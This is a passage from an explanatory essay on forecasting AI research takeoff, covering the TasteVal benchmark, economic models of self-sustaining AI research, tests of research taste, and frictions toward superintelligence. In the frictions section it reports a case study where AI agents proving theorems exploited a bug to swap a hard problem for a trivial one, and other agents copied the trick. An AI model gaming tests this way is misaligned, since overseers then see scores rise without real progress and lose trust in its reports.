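The calculation assumes that the mix of work stays the same, though it could change. Lifland expects companies with huge numbers of AI researchers to move towards projects that need more thought and fewer expensive experiments. But some of the work is slow for reasons other than a lack of skill. In the AI Futures Model, faster coding helps less and less because the company runs short of chips to test its ideas on, so progress depends heavily on research taste.

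### What TasteVal adds

Until October 2026, forecasters had to guess how fast AI's research taste was improving. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn measured one part of it directly and found that the best model beat the human experts. They then put their trend into the August version of the AI Futures Model and used Kokotajlo's estimates for everything else. This raised the share of simulations in which taste alone drives an accelerating takeoff from 51% to 88%, and moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028.

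They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that a trend since December 2025 will continue, that the trend holds on frontier projects as well as on a single chip, and that AI is getting better at choosing problems as quickly as at designing experiments.

Forecasts also depend on how they measure progress. The efficiency of models has grown much faster than the quality of their final results, which can happen because returns diminish within each attempt. If doubling the computation improves a result by only 5%, a model that reaches the old result in half the time may end up only 5% ahead. Takeoff forecasts use the efficiency trend because they treat efficiency as a proxy for the value of an experiment. If progress depends more on results that no amount of ordinary searching would reach, the slower trend in quality may be the better guide.

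Real research also rarely comes with a clear score. For four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method, so models had to work out what counted as progress. The efficiency of the two models they tested fell by about half, although with only four tasks the drop could be due to chance. The human experts never tried this version, so we don't know how much their efficiency would have fallen. The transcripts showed a more specific weakness in Claude Fable 5.1, which seldom repeated a run to check how much results varied. The strongest experts measured the variation between identical runs first, then ignored any improvement smaller than that.

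Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 final submissions from AI models, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. Neither did about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs. The human experts' submissions contained no inventions either: 20% followed a standard recipe, 72% combined existing methods and 8% modified one. Perhaps neither models nor people have much reason to invent anything in forty hours on one chip, in which case we can't use the benchmark to tell which of them could.

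In an economic model by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, whether AI research becomes self-sustaining depends on how much of the work still goes to people. When Jaffe and Sherburn added their estimate to the model, AI research became self-sustaining across most of the plausible range, provided that AI directed every experiment and no research money went to people. If a third of the money still went to human researchers, AI research became self-sustaining only under the more favourable assumptions, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending.

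### Choosing the problem

Three other 2026 tests come closer to measuring whether AI can choose what to work on. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) showed models pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers agreed with each other an estimated 77% of the time. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, a study in political economy, Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models the literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The proposals matched the broad directions of the published research but fell far short of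 matching its concrete approaches.

These results fit the idea that choosing problems is part of the slow tenth. But two of the tests reward a model for resembling people. An AI with better but unfamiliar taste would score low on both, because it would disagree with the experts in *TASTE* and, in *IdeaTaste*, propose work that nobody had published. TasteVal avoids this by scoring what the experiments achieve, but it has to fix the problem in advance. To test the choice of problem fairly, somebody would have to let models pursue their own questions for months or years and see which questions led to useful results.

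### Frictions that the equations leave out

Genewein and colleagues' 2026 report *From AGI to ASI* lists several other things that could slow progress from human-level AI to superintelligence. In the terms used here, each would lower *m*, raise *b* or enlarge the part of research that doesn't speed up.

Evaluation may be the most serious problem. A company can improve its AI only if it can tell which version is better, and that gets harder once people can no longer judge the AI's work. Strong optimisation also exploits flaws in automatic tests. In a case study that Genewein and colleagues describe, AI agents were proving theorems for a simulated conference when one discovered a bug that let it swap a hard problem for a trivial one. Other agents copied the trick, though some denounced it and tried to alert the organisers. If something similar happened in AI research, test scores would keep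 rising after real progress had stopped.

The report also discusses an "abstraction barrier". A language model trained only on writing from before Newton, no matter how much, seems unlikely to arrive at general relativity, because it would lack calculus and the modern idea of gravitation. Today's models inherit such concepts from us, so their progress might stop once they have exhausted the ways of combining them. The AI proofs of 2026 don't settle this, since they mostly recombined known ideas but got very far by doing so. Even with such a barrier, millions of human-level copies could achieve much more together than any one of them could alone.

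New concepts about the physical world would also need to be tested in it. This would firmly limit the speed of hardware progress, while software progress would mostly have to wait for training runs. Genewein and colleagues weigh these obstacles against the ease of adding AI researchers. At the growth in effective compute they assume, a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers for the same money after little more than a year, while the chip industry took decades to expand its human workforce by that factor. The extra researchers would still have to share the same chips for their experiments.

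Governments or companies could also slow the process on purpose, after an accident or because the public demands it. The AI Futures Project's forecasts since August 2026 deliberately exclude this and give dates for a world that develops AI as fast as the technology allows. In November, the forecasters called for a pause or a substantial slowdown.
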